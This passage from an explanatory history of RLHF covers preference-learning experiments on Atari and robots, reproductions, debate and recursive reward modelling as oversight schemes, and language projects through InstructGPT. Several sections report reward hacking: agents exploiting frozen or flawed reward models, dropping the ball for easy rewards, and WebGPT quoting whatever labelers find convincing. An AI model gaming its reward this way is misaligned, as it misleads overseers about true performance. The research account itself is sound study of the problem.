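Choosing pairs by disagreement didn't reliably help, and on some tasks the policy did better when the system picked pairs at random. Christiano and colleagues call their measure of uncertainty crude and would have preferred to estimate how much the system was likely to learn from each answer, as the Paris group had done with APRIL. Another variant trained a single reward model instead of an ensemble. It also had to pick pairs at random, because disagreement requires more than one model, so a fair test of averaging compares it with the three-model ensemble using random pairs. The paper plots both variants, along with one that lacked the penalty on large weights,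 but doesn't discuss how much averaging or the penalty contributed.

On the robot tasks, the researchers would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results from single frames as from clips. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per comparison but less per frame. The researchers did not run this test on Atari because the reward model there needs several consecutive frames anyway. People often found longer Atari clips easier to compare, though, because they gave more context.

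In another variant, the simulated judge scored each clip with its total true reward, and the reward model learned to predict that score. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because rewards there vary enormously in size, so a network trained to predict exact totals is fitted mainly to the extremes. On Atari, where the researchers had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, scores worked better on some games and comparisons on others. Because a program gave these scores without error, the experiment did not test the main argument for comparisons, that people give them more consistently than scores.

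The most revealing change was to ask all the questions at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to win any, so it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. The simulated answers were all correct, so human error cannot have been the cause. Christiano and colleagues attribute the failure to the change in the agent's behaviour during training. Early clips show only what an untrained policy does, and a reward model fitted to them captures only part of the true reward. A beginner at Pong loses many points and wins few, so the early clips probably taught the reward model more about missing the ball than about scoring. Leike and colleagues describe the same failure as one in which the agent reaches situations that nobody has judged, the reward model overestimates some of them, and the policy learns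 to seek those out. In the full method, a labeler would soon compare clips of long rallies with clips of points won and would prefer the points. Christiano and colleagues concluded that feedback has to continue while the policy trains.

### Reproductions

OpenAI released code for the method, a package called RL-Teacher, in August 2017. According to OpenAI's *Gathering human feedback*, it had fewer than 1,000 lines, not counting the agents, and included a web page for comparing clips. One of its ready-made agents used PPO. That may be why some later papers, including *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), state that the 2017 experiments used PPO, although PPO appeared a month after the 2017 paper.

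Matthew Rahtz's *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018) is the most detailed independent account of the system, which Rahtz rebuilt as a side project. The work took eight months instead of the planned three, and most of the working hours went into debugging. Rahtz also spent about $850 on rented computers. One bug, a failure to normalise the images used to train the reward model, delayed the project by a couple of months. The model still predicted preferences accurately, so the usual check didn't reveal that its rewards were useless for training a policy. In another case, correcting an error in the reward model stopped the agent from learning, although the model's accuracy looked the same before and after. Both cases suggest that accuracy on held-out comparisons doesn't reliably predict whether a reward model will train a good policy.

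Rahtz eventually got three tasks to work. Moving a dot to the centre of a square and playing Pong used simulated answers, while staying level with other cars in Enduro used human ones. Enduro took about two and a half hours, including an hour to give the first 500 answers. According to Rahtz's notes to the code, *Learning from human preferences*, these results did not need the ensemble, the falling rate of questions, the penalty on large weights or the allowance for random answers. Random pairs seemed to work better than pairs chosen by disagreement, perhaps because disagreement picks out strange clips at the expense of common situations. Rahtz left out the allowance for random answers believing that it would not affect training, but the example of the wrong key shows that it does.

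The notes also describe what the reward model may have learned in two games. In Pong, it seemed to give a small reward each time the agent hit the ball, even though the simulated answers depended only on points. This fits the idea that a learned reward can guide a policy better than the true one, but rewarding every hit would also encourage endless rallies if nothing corrected it. In Enduro, the answers covered almost every position a car could take on the road, so the network may have memorised positions instead of learning a general rule, though Christiano and colleagues did not test for this.

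A single run can also be misleading. In Rahtz's reproduction, settings that had worked once on the moving dot, the simplest task, succeeded in only one of three repeats. The 2017 human results on any one task could therefore have come out noticeably better or worse by chance, so the overall pattern across the fifteen tasks is more reliable than the ranking on any one of them.

Cao, Wong and Lin (2020), in *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the method on five of the robot tasks, using PPO instead of TRPO and simulated answers. With 1,400 answers, the method reached a reward of about 300 on Swimmer, compared with 150 for PPO trained on the true reward. It also did better on Walker and about the same on Hopper and Cheetah. This supports the surprising 2017 finding that a learned reward can beat the true one. Cao and colleagues then replaced the plain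 choice between clips with a grade from 0 to 1 and got higher rewards on most tasks. However, the grade depends on how good the better clip is, not on the gap between the two, so a near-tie between two excellent clips counts as a strong preference.

*DIY RLHF*, by programmers at the consultancy AE Studio, describes a smaller version for one person, which pauses training until that person finishes a batch of comparisons. The agent learned to balance a pole on a cart in under 30 minutes. In Pong it could return the ball only in the lower half of the screen, and in Donkey Kong it got stuck near the first ladder. The team expected more training to fix both problems but did not try it.

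### Comparisons in robotics since

Roboticists still learn rewards from comparisons, though often of whole attempts instead of short clips. Torne and colleagues argue that clips from different stages of a long task are hard to compare, and that "which is better?" has no clear answer when one attempt is faster and the other safer. They let people name qualities such as speed or carefulness and compare two full attempts on each. On four tasks with a real robot arm, including folding shorts and setting a table, the resulting policies beat the next-best method by 38 percentage points on average. Other researchers do without new human answers. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a general reward model on more than a million recordings. Some of the training used comparisons that a program generated, for example by pairing a successful attempt with a copy that runs partly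 backwards. The problem from Pong also persists in robotics, where *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 114 such methods, cites an experiment in which training a robot against a fixed learned reward raised its success rate but also made it handle the wrong object more often.

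## Moving to language: the reasons and the tasks chosen

Comparing clips works only where a person can see which clip is better. In 2018 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published three proposals for extending human feedback to work that people cannot check unaided. These proposals were the main safety reason for moving to text, because a person who needs help judging an answer will usually get that help in words. Researchers in language processing also wanted human judgements, because the automatic scores they used as rewards were poor.

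### Judging what people cannot check

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how hard they are to supervise. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block with a robot gripper. They can judge a simulated robot's backflip but not demonstrate it, and the 2017 method covers such cases. On harder tasks, a flaw may be so subtle that a person can't tell whether an answer is right, even after reading an explanation.

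For these tasks, Irving and colleagues proposed a debate between two AI agents. Both agents answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them said the most true and useful things. Only one agent can win, so each gains by exposing the other's errors. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The person only has to follow the passport problem once an agent raises it, rather than think of it themselves. The scheme depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treat as a question for experiment.

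They also show how a short debate can settle a question far too big for the judge. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below about a billion. She must also give totals for the lower and upper halves of that range, and these must add up to her first figure. If the first figure is wrong, at least one of the two totals is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 30 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge can test whether it is prime.

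In complexity theory terms, a judge who can do only quick calculations and checks a single agent's answer can settle problems in the class NP, whose correct answers are quick to verify. With debate and perfect play on both sides, the same judge can settle everything in PSPACE, the class of problems that need only a moderate amount of memory, however long they take. Most computer scientists believe this class is much larger. Irving and colleagues offer the result as an analogy, since people are not algorithms and no one expects a trained network to play perfectly. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) also point out a theoretical weakness, which is that the result lets the honest debater run exponentially long computations. They designed new rules that let the honest side win with a feasible amount of work, even against a dishonest side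 that does exponentially more.

In 2018, Irving and colleagues eventually wanted agents to debate in ordinary language, but the dialogue systems of the time were too weak, so they used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier, a program that names the digit, and it saw only the few pixels that the two agents chose to reveal. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent with six pixels and from 48.2 to 85.2 percent with four. Since no person judged these debates, the experiment did not test the central claim about people. For debates with human judges, Irving and colleagues planned to train a reward model on people's verdicts, as in the 2017 paper, and have it judge most of the debates.

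In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed a related method called iterated amplification, which builds up a training signal for a hard problem by combining solutions to easier parts of it. Their experiments used only algorithmic problems.

The DeepMind proposal, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), came a month later. It set out a research programme in which a reward model learns what the user wants and a separate policy learns how to achieve it. The programme assumes that a network can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks it is easier to judge an outcome than to produce it.

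For tasks that are too hard for people to judge unaided, Leike and colleagues suggested recursive reward modelling, in which people first train assistants with the same method and then use them to help judge the next system. Their example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Judging it directly would mean reading a whole novel each time, so assistants would summarize the plot, check the grammar and report on how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is simpler than writing the novel, and a person can check the results more easily. Leike and colleagues left open whether the assistants' mistakes would add up from one level to the next. They also questioned whether truth still has the advantage in debate when facts are hard to check, and whether people can judge fairly between debaters more persuasive than themselves.

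The help in the novel example is nearly all text, but Leike and colleagues list language as only one of ten approaches. They liked it because people find it natural to give feedback in words, and because a reward model built around language might generalize better and be easier to understand. The experiments they proposed were still games and simulations with the score hidden from the agent.

### The reasons given in 2019

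The three people who wrote the debate paper also co-wrote the 2019 paper that applied the method to text. In its conclusion, Ziegler and colleagues gave a safety reason and a capability reason for the move. The safety reason was that debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling all require people and models to communicate, and people communicate complex ideas in language. They conceded that language models were probably not ready for these schemes in full, but they pointed to a 2019 experiment by Ethan Perez and colleagues in which debaters who quoted from a text helped a question-answering system to generalize. They regarded training on simple human preferences about text as a step in the same direction.

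The capability reason is that supervised training gives a model no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. The model learns to continue human text, but when it writes by itself, it has to continue its own text, mistakes included. Reinforcement learning provides that practice because the model trains on what it has written, but this requires a reward. Ziegler and colleagues thought dialogue was a particularly strong case, because a long conversation gives the model more chances to drift away from its training data, and because it is hard to specify the goal of a conversation without asking the person taking part.

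Stiennon and colleagues repeated the safety motive in 2020. They wrote that when a summarizer makes up facts, the errors do little harm and are easy to spot, but that more powerful systems with more important jobs will make subtler and more dangerous errors.

The safety motive was therefore published from the start, alongside a wish for better text. The papers are less clear about whether OpenAI also made its language models larger for this plan. Three of the six people who wrote the GPT-2 paper (Alec Radford, Jeff Wu and Dario Amodei) worked on the 2019 project, so the two lines of research were close. However, Ziegler and colleagues present pretraining as an advance they could build on, not as part of the safety work.

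### Rewards in language research

Researchers in language processing had used reinforcement learning since at least 2015, mostly with automatic scores as the reward. The usual scores were ROUGE for summaries and BLEU for translations, which both measure overlap with a reference text that a person wrote. These scores take almost no computation, but a good summary gets a low score if its wording differs from the reference. Romain Paulus and colleagues trained a summarizer on ROUGE in 2017 and concluded that maximizing the score can make summaries worse. Leike and colleagues gave BLEU as an example of a widely used objective that does not match what people want.

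Some researchers had already used human feedback to train language systems. According to Ziegler and colleagues, Julia Kreutzer, Joshua Uyheng and Stefan Riezler learned a reward for translation from people's evaluations in 2018, and Braden Hancock and colleagues improved a chatbot in 2019 by asking people what it should have said instead. Hancock's group used the answers as further examples for supervised training, so it needed no reward model. Natasha Jaques and colleagues, whose KL penalty the text projects adopted, worked with preferences that people reveal indirectly in conversation.

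The closest parallel was *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019), by a group at the Technical University of Darmstadt and Bar-Ilan University, published in the same month as Ziegler and colleagues' paper. The group used existing ratings of 2,500 summaries for training instead of collecting new judgements. Each of 500 news articles had five summaries, four from summarization programs and one by a person, and five crowd workers had rated each summary.

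These ratings allowed a direct test of the automatic scores. ROUGE can rank whole summarization systems reliably when researchers average it over many articles. But reinforcement learning requires a score that can identify the best of several summaries of one article, and ROUGE did this badly. Its correlation with the human ratings was between 0.26 and 0.29, and BLEU's was between 0.26 and 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement. Böhm and colleagues called a summary good if its average rating was at least 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1, and it was among the best two of the five for its article. Only about 40 percent of the summaries that ROUGE picked out as good met this standard.

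They then trained reward models to predict either the rating itself or which of two summaries people had rated higher. The second method uses the 2017 paper's formula, with one score for a whole summary in place of the summed rewards of a clip. Five summaries of an article make ten pairs, so 500 articles yield up to 5,000 comparisons. Training on pairs usually worked better than predicting ratings. The best reward model used BERT, a pretrained language model from Google, to process the article and the summary, and it needed no reference summary. Its scores had a correlation of about 0.5 with human ratings, and 56 percent of the summaries it identified as good were in fact good.

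In the most direct test, Böhm and colleagues retrained a ROUGE-trained summarizer on the learned reward instead. Its ROUGE score fell, but its average human rating rose from 1.75 to 2.20 out of 3, and people rated its summary higher for 75 percent of the articles, against 15 percent for the original. This is good evidence that raising ROUGE and raising human ratings are different goals, though it comes from three people reading summaries of 20 articles. In another test, with five people and 30 articles, a system trained on the learned reward scored 2.52, while two existing systems scored 2.27 and 1.66. That result is weaker evidence for the learned reward, because the system's design was also different and its training included a hand-written bonus for choosing sentences from the start of the article.

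The Darmstadt group independently developed the same basic method for summaries, with far less data. Ziegler and colleagues described the group's work as concurrent and said it studied the news task in more detail. Their own contribution was to use a large pretrained model as both policy and reward model, to collect new judgements as the policy changed, and to try several tasks.

### Style and summaries

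The first of these tasks was to continue a story. The model got 32 to 64 tokens from a book and added 24 more, and labelers chose the most "positive and happy" of four continuations or, in a separate task, the most "vividly descriptive". Judging these continuations is about as close as a text task comes to judging the backflip, because no one has a formula for vivid description but a reader can recognise it in seconds.

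Another advantage of happy text is that a program can recognise it fairly well. Ziegler and colleagues trained a classifier on Amazon reviews to tell positive from negative ones and used its answers in place of labelers', much as the game score had been used on Atari. With 20,000 to 60,000 of these answers, the policy did nearly as well as one trained directly on the classifier's score. People preferred the results of the model trained on human choices to those of the one trained with the classifier 77 percent of the time.

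Summaries are harder to judge, because the labeler has to read a source text and weigh what the summary includes, leaves out and gets wrong. Ziegler and colleagues used news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, and Reddit posts whose writers had added their own summary after the letters TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"). Both collections come with human-written summaries, so they could compare the method with imitation and with earlier systems. Labelers liked that the resulting models mostly copied whole sentences from the source.

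Stiennon and colleagues kept the Reddit posts and stopped training on news. Newspaper articles put the main facts at the top, so a program that copies the first three sentences does very well. Labelers preferred those three sentences to the human-written summaries, and the researchers generally agreed when they checked. T5, a Google model trained by imitation, also beat the human-written news summaries while copying heavily from the articles. Because copying almost solves the task, news leaves little room to show what human feedback can add. Copying did poorly on Reddit, where posts may take longer to get to the point.

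The change of data is probably only part of the explanation. In 2019, labelers had preferred the first three sentences to the human-written summary on Reddit too, 97 percent of the time. By 2020 the researchers were training labelers closely and had cut about three million posts to 123,169. They kept posts from forums that a general reader can follow, with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens so that length would influence the judgements less. News remained useful for testing whether a model trained on Reddit could summarize something else.

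### Whole books

Summarising books was the first large test of the 2018 proposals. Wu and colleagues describe their method as a form of iterated amplification. They say it is also recursive reward modelling if the lower-level summaries are seen as helping the person who judges the higher-level ones.

A program cuts the book into passages of about 600 tokens, which gives around 200 passages for an average book. The model summarizes each passage in at most 128 tokens. The program joins 10 to 13 of these summaries, and the model summarizes the result. The joining and summarizing are repeated, usually at three levels above the passages, until one summary covers the whole book. At every step the model also reads its summaries of what came before, so it can follow the story.

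Labelers judge each summary only against the text the model was given at that step. They need about two and a half minutes to read a passage from the book and one and a half to compare two summaries of it. Reading and summarizing a whole book takes more than 50 times as long as one of these small tasks. In the time labelers spent on the roughly 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons, they could have summarized at most 2,000 whole books.

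For the final test, Wu and colleagues used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the website Goodreads. They chose new books because the model might have learned about older ones in training. When they gave GPT-3 a standard test of questions about older books and films, it beat earlier systems on most measures without seeing the stories or any summaries. Two labelers read each new book, each wrote a summary, and they rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7.

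The best model, with 175 billion parameters, scored 6 on just over 5 percent of its summaries and 5 on more than 15 percent. Human summaries sometimes got the same scores but were much better on average. Reinforcement learning clearly improved on imitation at this size, but less so with 6 billion parameters. A model trained only on the opening passages of books and the first level above them did about as well as one trained on all levels. Further training on all levels made the largest model noticeably worse, and Wu and colleagues could not explain why.

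Leike and colleagues had left open whether mistakes would add up, and in these results they did. Summaries of whole books got much lower ratings than the summaries at any single step, and labelers agreed with one another less when the text they had to judge from was muddled. The design made this likely, because a labeler who sees only the model's earlier summaries cannot notice that one of them is wrong. Wu and colleagues would have liked to let labelers and models consult the original book, but their models could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time.

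Splitting up a book also loses information that no single passage contains. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model was given only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. A clue in a mystery novel may look trivial until the last chapter, and a slow build-up of resentment may never be important enough to include in any one summary. The finished summaries often read like lists of events.

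The book project also provided an unusually fair test of judging summaries against writing them, because the same trained labelers did both. On single passages, a 6-billion-parameter model trained on 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one trained on 10,000 demonstrations. With 10,000 of each, it clearly beat a model trained on 20,000 demonstrations. Labelers also worked about three times as fast when comparing, partly because they compared three summaries of the same passage at once. Comparisons were therefore the better use of their time once the model had learned the basics from demonstrations.

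### Answering questions with a browser

A labeler comparing two summaries can check them against the source text, but an answer to a general question has no such source, and checking it may take expertise. Nakano and colleagues therefore had the model supply evidence for its answers. According to their acknowledgements, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano suggested the project, and Dario Amodei suggested working on factual errors in language models.

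WebGPT receives a text description of a web page and responds with a command to search with Bing, follow a link, find a phrase, scroll, go back or quote a passage. After each command it receives a new description, which is its only record of what it has done. When it stops browsing, it writes an answer from the quoted passages, which become its references. Most questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. An ordinary pretrained model has not been trained to use the commands, so people first answered about 6,000 questions in the same browser to provide demonstrations.

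Labelers compared pairs of answers for accuracy, coherence and usefulness. Because the answers included references, labelers could judge whether the sources supported a claim. That is easier than judging whether the claim is true, and two labelers are more likely to agree on it.

The best system produced 64 answers to each question and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56 percent of the time. New contractors, who saw the answers without references, preferred the system's answers to the top-voted Reddit answers 69 percent of the time. Nakano and colleagues took the 56 percent figure as a sign that human feedback was essential, since a perfect imitator of the demonstrators should be preferred only half the time. They acknowledged that an imitator might do better by being more consistent than people.

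This system was not strictly RLHF, because its policy had trained only on demonstrations. Using a reward model to choose the best of 64 answers beat the plain imitator 68 percent of the time, while reinforcement learning on the same kind of reward model beat it 58 percent of the time. Combining the two added little. Extra attempts may help especially on the web, because the system can visit many pages and then decide which were useful. Nakano and colleagues also suspected that reinforcement learning over-optimized the reward model more easily than choosing among answers did. WebGPT's results therefore support learning a reward from comparisons, but not using reinforcement learning to optimize for it.

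The system was less reliable on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Its answers were true 75 percent of the time and both true and informative 54 percent of the time, better than GPT-3 but worse than people. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, it replied that you might cut yourself. But it found a bad source when asked whether wishing for something while dreaming of it brings success, and replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

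References also have a drawback, because training rewards the model for quoting whatever labelers find convincing, even if other evidence points the other way. Nakano and colleagues saw early signs of this in how WebGPT accepted the assumptions built into a question. They suggested debate as a remedy, with models trained to find evidence for and against each claim.

### Any instruction

In each of these projects, the researchers could tell labelers what a good result looked like, even though they could not write it as a formula. Wu and colleagues expected this to become harder. They wrote that it is fairly clear what makes a good summary, but that people may disagree about good behaviour in more complex tasks. The InstructGPT researchers took on that problem in 2022, with customers' requests that ranged from brainstorming to rewriting a paragraph.

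In 2018, Leike and colleagues had suggested a reward model that takes a written instruction as input along with the agent's behaviour, so that one agent could learn many goals. In InstructGPT, the customer's prompt serves as that instruction, so the same response can score well for one prompt and badly for another.

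## Where training starts: pretrained models and human demonstrations

In the 2017 work, each policy began as a random network, and the first clips that labelers compared showed random behaviour. In a later project on Atari games, the agent imitated a person before it learned from comparisons. The text projects that followed began with a model that already wrote fluently, so its first responses were worth comparing.

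### Demonstrations and comparisons on Atari

Ibarz and colleagues wanted to fix two weaknesses of the 2017 method. An agent that explores at random reaches few interesting situations, so its clips look alike and comparing them teaches it little. Comparisons also convey information slowly, at a few hundred bits per hour of human work.

Their remedy was to add recordings of an expert game tester, between three and nine episodes per game. At 15 steps per second, that comes to between 12 and 84 minutes of play. They used six of the games from 2017 and added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where an agent has to explore a great deal before it scores. Training ran as follows:

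1. The policy imitates the recordings.
2. It plays the game, and the labeler compares 500 pairs of clips from its play.
3. The reward model trains on these comparisons.
4. The policy trains on the recordings again, this time with rewards from the reward model.
5. The policy plays 100,000 steps, the labeler compares some of the new clips, and the reward model trains further. This step repeats 500 times.

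The learning algorithm, deep Q-learning from demonstrations (DQfD), estimates how much reward will follow each action and nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate. To imitate the tester, it pushes the estimate for the tester's action above the others by a fixed margin. The agent keeps the recordings in memory permanently, so it continues to imitate the tester during reinforcement learning.

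In some runs, the recordings were also used to train the reward model. The system paired each clip from the policy's first play with a random clip of the tester and marked the tester's clip as better. The 500 initial comparisons thus produced 1,000 more without further human labeling. This assumes that the tester always plays better than the new policy.

The table gives average scores from these runs, with 6,800 simulated comparisons per game. The last column is for the same algorithm trained on the game's own score.

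| Game | Tester | Demonstrations and comparisons | Demonstrations and game score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

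Adding comparisons to imitation clearly helped. Ibarz and colleagues report in their abstract that the combination beat imitation alone in seven games, but their results section gives the number as eight. In six games it won under every condition, even with only 1,133 comparisons. The exception was Private Eye, where adding comparisons seriously hurt performance unless the reward model was also trained on the recordings.

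The value of the demonstrations depended on the game. Without them, the agent made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. In Qbert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons did better than one with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. Even a fifth of the recordings, typically a single episode, helped significantly. But in Enduro the tester played rather badly, and the demonstrations held the agent back. In Breakout, the best strategy is to tunnel behind the wall of blocks. The tester never did this, and marking the tester's clips as better lowered the agent's score.

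Human answers were better than simulated ones only in BeamRider and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Pong and Breakout, labelers cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes got more reward by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit at the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised deaths, which the game does not, and the agent became passive. They also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a particular direction, but this left it repeating the same behaviour without making progress. The 2017 Enduro result had suggested that human judgement can guide exploration, but demonstrations guided it more reliably on these harder games.

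Ibarz and colleagues also tested what happens when the comparisons stop. They froze the finished reward model from a successful run and used it to train a new agent from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent exploited flaws in the reward model, and its predicted score rose dramatically while its true score collapsed. One cause was timing. The learned reward only roughly matched the true one over short intervals, and in some games an agent can exploit a reward that comes at slightly the wrong moment.

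This is stronger evidence for continued feedback than the endless Pong rallies of 2017, because the frozen models had learned from a whole run's comparisons, not just early clips. They still failed, presumably because the new agent reached situations the old one had not. When comparisons continued during training, Ibarz and colleagues saw temporary drops in the true score but no lasting exploitation.

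### Who gets credit for the order

Of the projects from 2017 to 2022, the one by Ibarz and colleagues was the first to train by imitation and then from human comparisons. Earlier systems had already followed imitation with ordinary reinforcement learning. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, learned from human games before it played against itself, and DQfD, which Ibarz and colleagues used, came from earlier work by Todd Hester and others. Ibarz and colleagues' new step was to use a learned reward in the second stage, so the method also works where no score exists.

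In the 2019 survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues credit them with this extension of the 2017 method, but the text papers do not. Ziegler and colleagues cite the Atari project only as an example of reward learning in simple simulated environments. Ouyang and colleagues cite it among the origins of RLHF, but not for the order of the steps.

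The language researchers may not have needed the example of the Atari work, though some of them had co-written it. Supervised fine-tuning was already the usual way to adapt a pretrained model to a task, so a fine-tuned model was the obvious thing to improve with comparisons.

### Why text cannot start from a random network

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the policy already tries, so the policy must sometimes do something right. In Pong, even an untrained policy does, because a paddle that moves at random sometimes hits the ball. Training with comparisons alone made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge because an untrained policy doesn't meet this condition there.

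A random network is a far worse starting point for text. Ziegler and colleagues had their model write continuations of 24 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, which allows about 10¹¹³ different continuations, and they trained on two million. A random network would practically never write a sentence. A labeler choosing among four strings of gibberish would have no reason to prefer any of them, so the reward model would have nothing to learn.

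A pretrained model removes this obstacle even if it does the task badly. If it followed an instruction properly once in 20 attempts, each batch of 512 responses in InstructGPT's training would contain about 26 good ones to reinforce. If it succeeded once in a billion attempts, the whole run of 256,000 responses would most likely contain none.

Starting from a good model also makes the earliest comparisons more useful. For the two style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues got equally good results whether their 5,000 comparisons came from the starting model or from the policy as it changed. For summaries, using only comparisons of the starting model's output gave worse results, so pretraining did not entirely remove the need for new comparisons during training.

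### From pretrained models to demonstrations in text

Ziegler and colleagues started from the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and mostly did without demonstrations. For the style tasks, they first trained it further on BookCorpus, a collection of books, so that its output would read like a novel. Nobody had picked those books for being happy or vividly descriptive, so they didn't demonstrate the styles the tasks aimed for. For summaries, they put "TL;DR:" after the text and let the model continue. Before any fine-tuning, only 6 of 30 summaries of Reddit posts were accurate, and 6 of 30 summaries of news articles.

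They also tried starting from a model already trained on human-written summaries, which greatly reduced copying. Policies that started from plain GPT-2 copied whole sentences 71 percent of the time on Reddit and 98 percent on news, compared with 6 and 30 percent for policies that started from the supervised model. Labelers had applied the same instructions in both cases, so the starting model determined how the policy learned to please them.

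The models with a supervised start copied less but made more mistakes. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each model on each dataset. The copying models produced 26 accurate summaries on Reddit and 29 on news, while the models with a supervised start produced 11 and 20. These models paraphrased badly, for example by swapping people's names or running separate sentences together. Supervised training alone had produced 8 and 19 accurate summaries, so most of the errors came from the starting model, and reinforcement learning removed few of them. Labelers preferred the copying models for 80 percent of Reddit posts and 74 percent of news articles, although the models with a supervised start had better ROUGE scores. These results show that the policy keeps many of its initial behaviors, good and bad, but not that demonstrations improve the final policy.

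Stiennon and colleagues nevertheless made supervised training the standard first step. They trained every model on the Reddit posters' own summaries, which cost nothing to collect. The resulting summarizer wrote summaries for labelers to compare, and both the policy and the reward model began as copies of it.

PPO needs a value function, which does the same job as the critic in the 2017 Atari experiments. Stiennon and colleagues used a separate network for it because, if it shared parameters with the policy, its early updates could partly destroy what the policy had learned in pretraining. The KL penalty also kept the policy close to the supervised summarizer.

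OpenAI had no ready-made collection of instructions and good answers for training InstructGPT. Customers seldom sent instructions to GPT-3 because it was bad at following them, so labelers wrote most of the prompts for the first stage, as well as the answers. Of the 12,725 training prompts, 11,295 came from labelers and 1,430 from customers. There were fewer distinct instructions than prompts, because the researchers made several prompts from one instruction by combining it with different sets of examples. Most answers to the labelers' prompts were short, with a median of 18 tokens.

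In January 2021, OpenAI gave customers an early model trained only on demonstrations, and the instructions they typed into it became most of the prompts for the later stages. Supervised fine-tuning thus gave OpenAI both a starting policy and realistic examples of what people would ask.

Ouyang and colleagues trained the supervised models for 16 epochs, or passes through the data. The loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise after one epoch, which is normally a sign of overfitting and a reason to stop, but the reward model's scores and human ratings kept improving. This is probably because the loss depends on how much probability a model gives to one labeler's exact words, while a request for a story about a frog has many good answers. The researchers chose the final supervised models by their reward model scores, so human comparisons influenced even the models trained only by imitation.

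According to the paper's appendix, reinforcement learning started from a separate model that had trained on the demonstrations for two epochs, with 10 percent ordinary pretraining text mixed in because this helped PPO. The paper's well-known three-step diagram simplifies this, suggesting that reinforcement learning continued from the 16-epoch model. That model was a baseline in evaluations.

### Does fine-tuning teach anything new?

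If the starting model matters so much, the later stages may mostly select among things it can already do. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) offers this as one way to think about InstructGPT, saying that the training "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts alone. The post's reason is that this training used less than 2 percent of the computing and data that went into pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues report that pretraining the largest GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, compared with 4.9 for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for reinforcement learning. A petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second.

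A small training budget makes large new abilities unlikely but doesn't rule them out. Behaviour outside the fine-tuning data is better evidence that the abilities came from pretraining. About 96 percent of InstructGPT's fine-tuning data was in English. Given a request in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 produced more story assignments in French, while InstructGPT wrote the story. GPT-3 could evidently already produce French, and fine-tuning changed how it responded to the request. However, InstructGPT answered the same request in Swedish mostly in English, and the researchers had picked these prompts to illustrate the point.

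Labelers also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The smaller model is very unlikely to have contained more knowledge, so labelers must have preferred how it answered. In *LIMA* (2023), Chunting Zhou, Pengfei Liu and colleagues took this idea further by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without any preference comparisons. People rated its responses as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43 percent of cases.

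If the abilities are all there, a good enough prompt should bring them out too. Two InstructGPT researchers competed to find the best text to put before GPT-3's instructions, each spending an hour on the search. The winning text helped GPT-3 a lot, but people still preferred InstructGPT's responses 71 percent of the time, down from 85 percent without it. This shows that fine-tuning is much more effective than casual prompting, but an hour's search is too weak a test to settle whether fine-tuning adds any ability.

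The Atari results show that reinforcement learning on a learned reward can teach new skills. The tester lost at Pong by an average of eight points, but the agent that began by imitating those games later won by 19. However, that agent practiced for 50 million steps and had little else to learn from.

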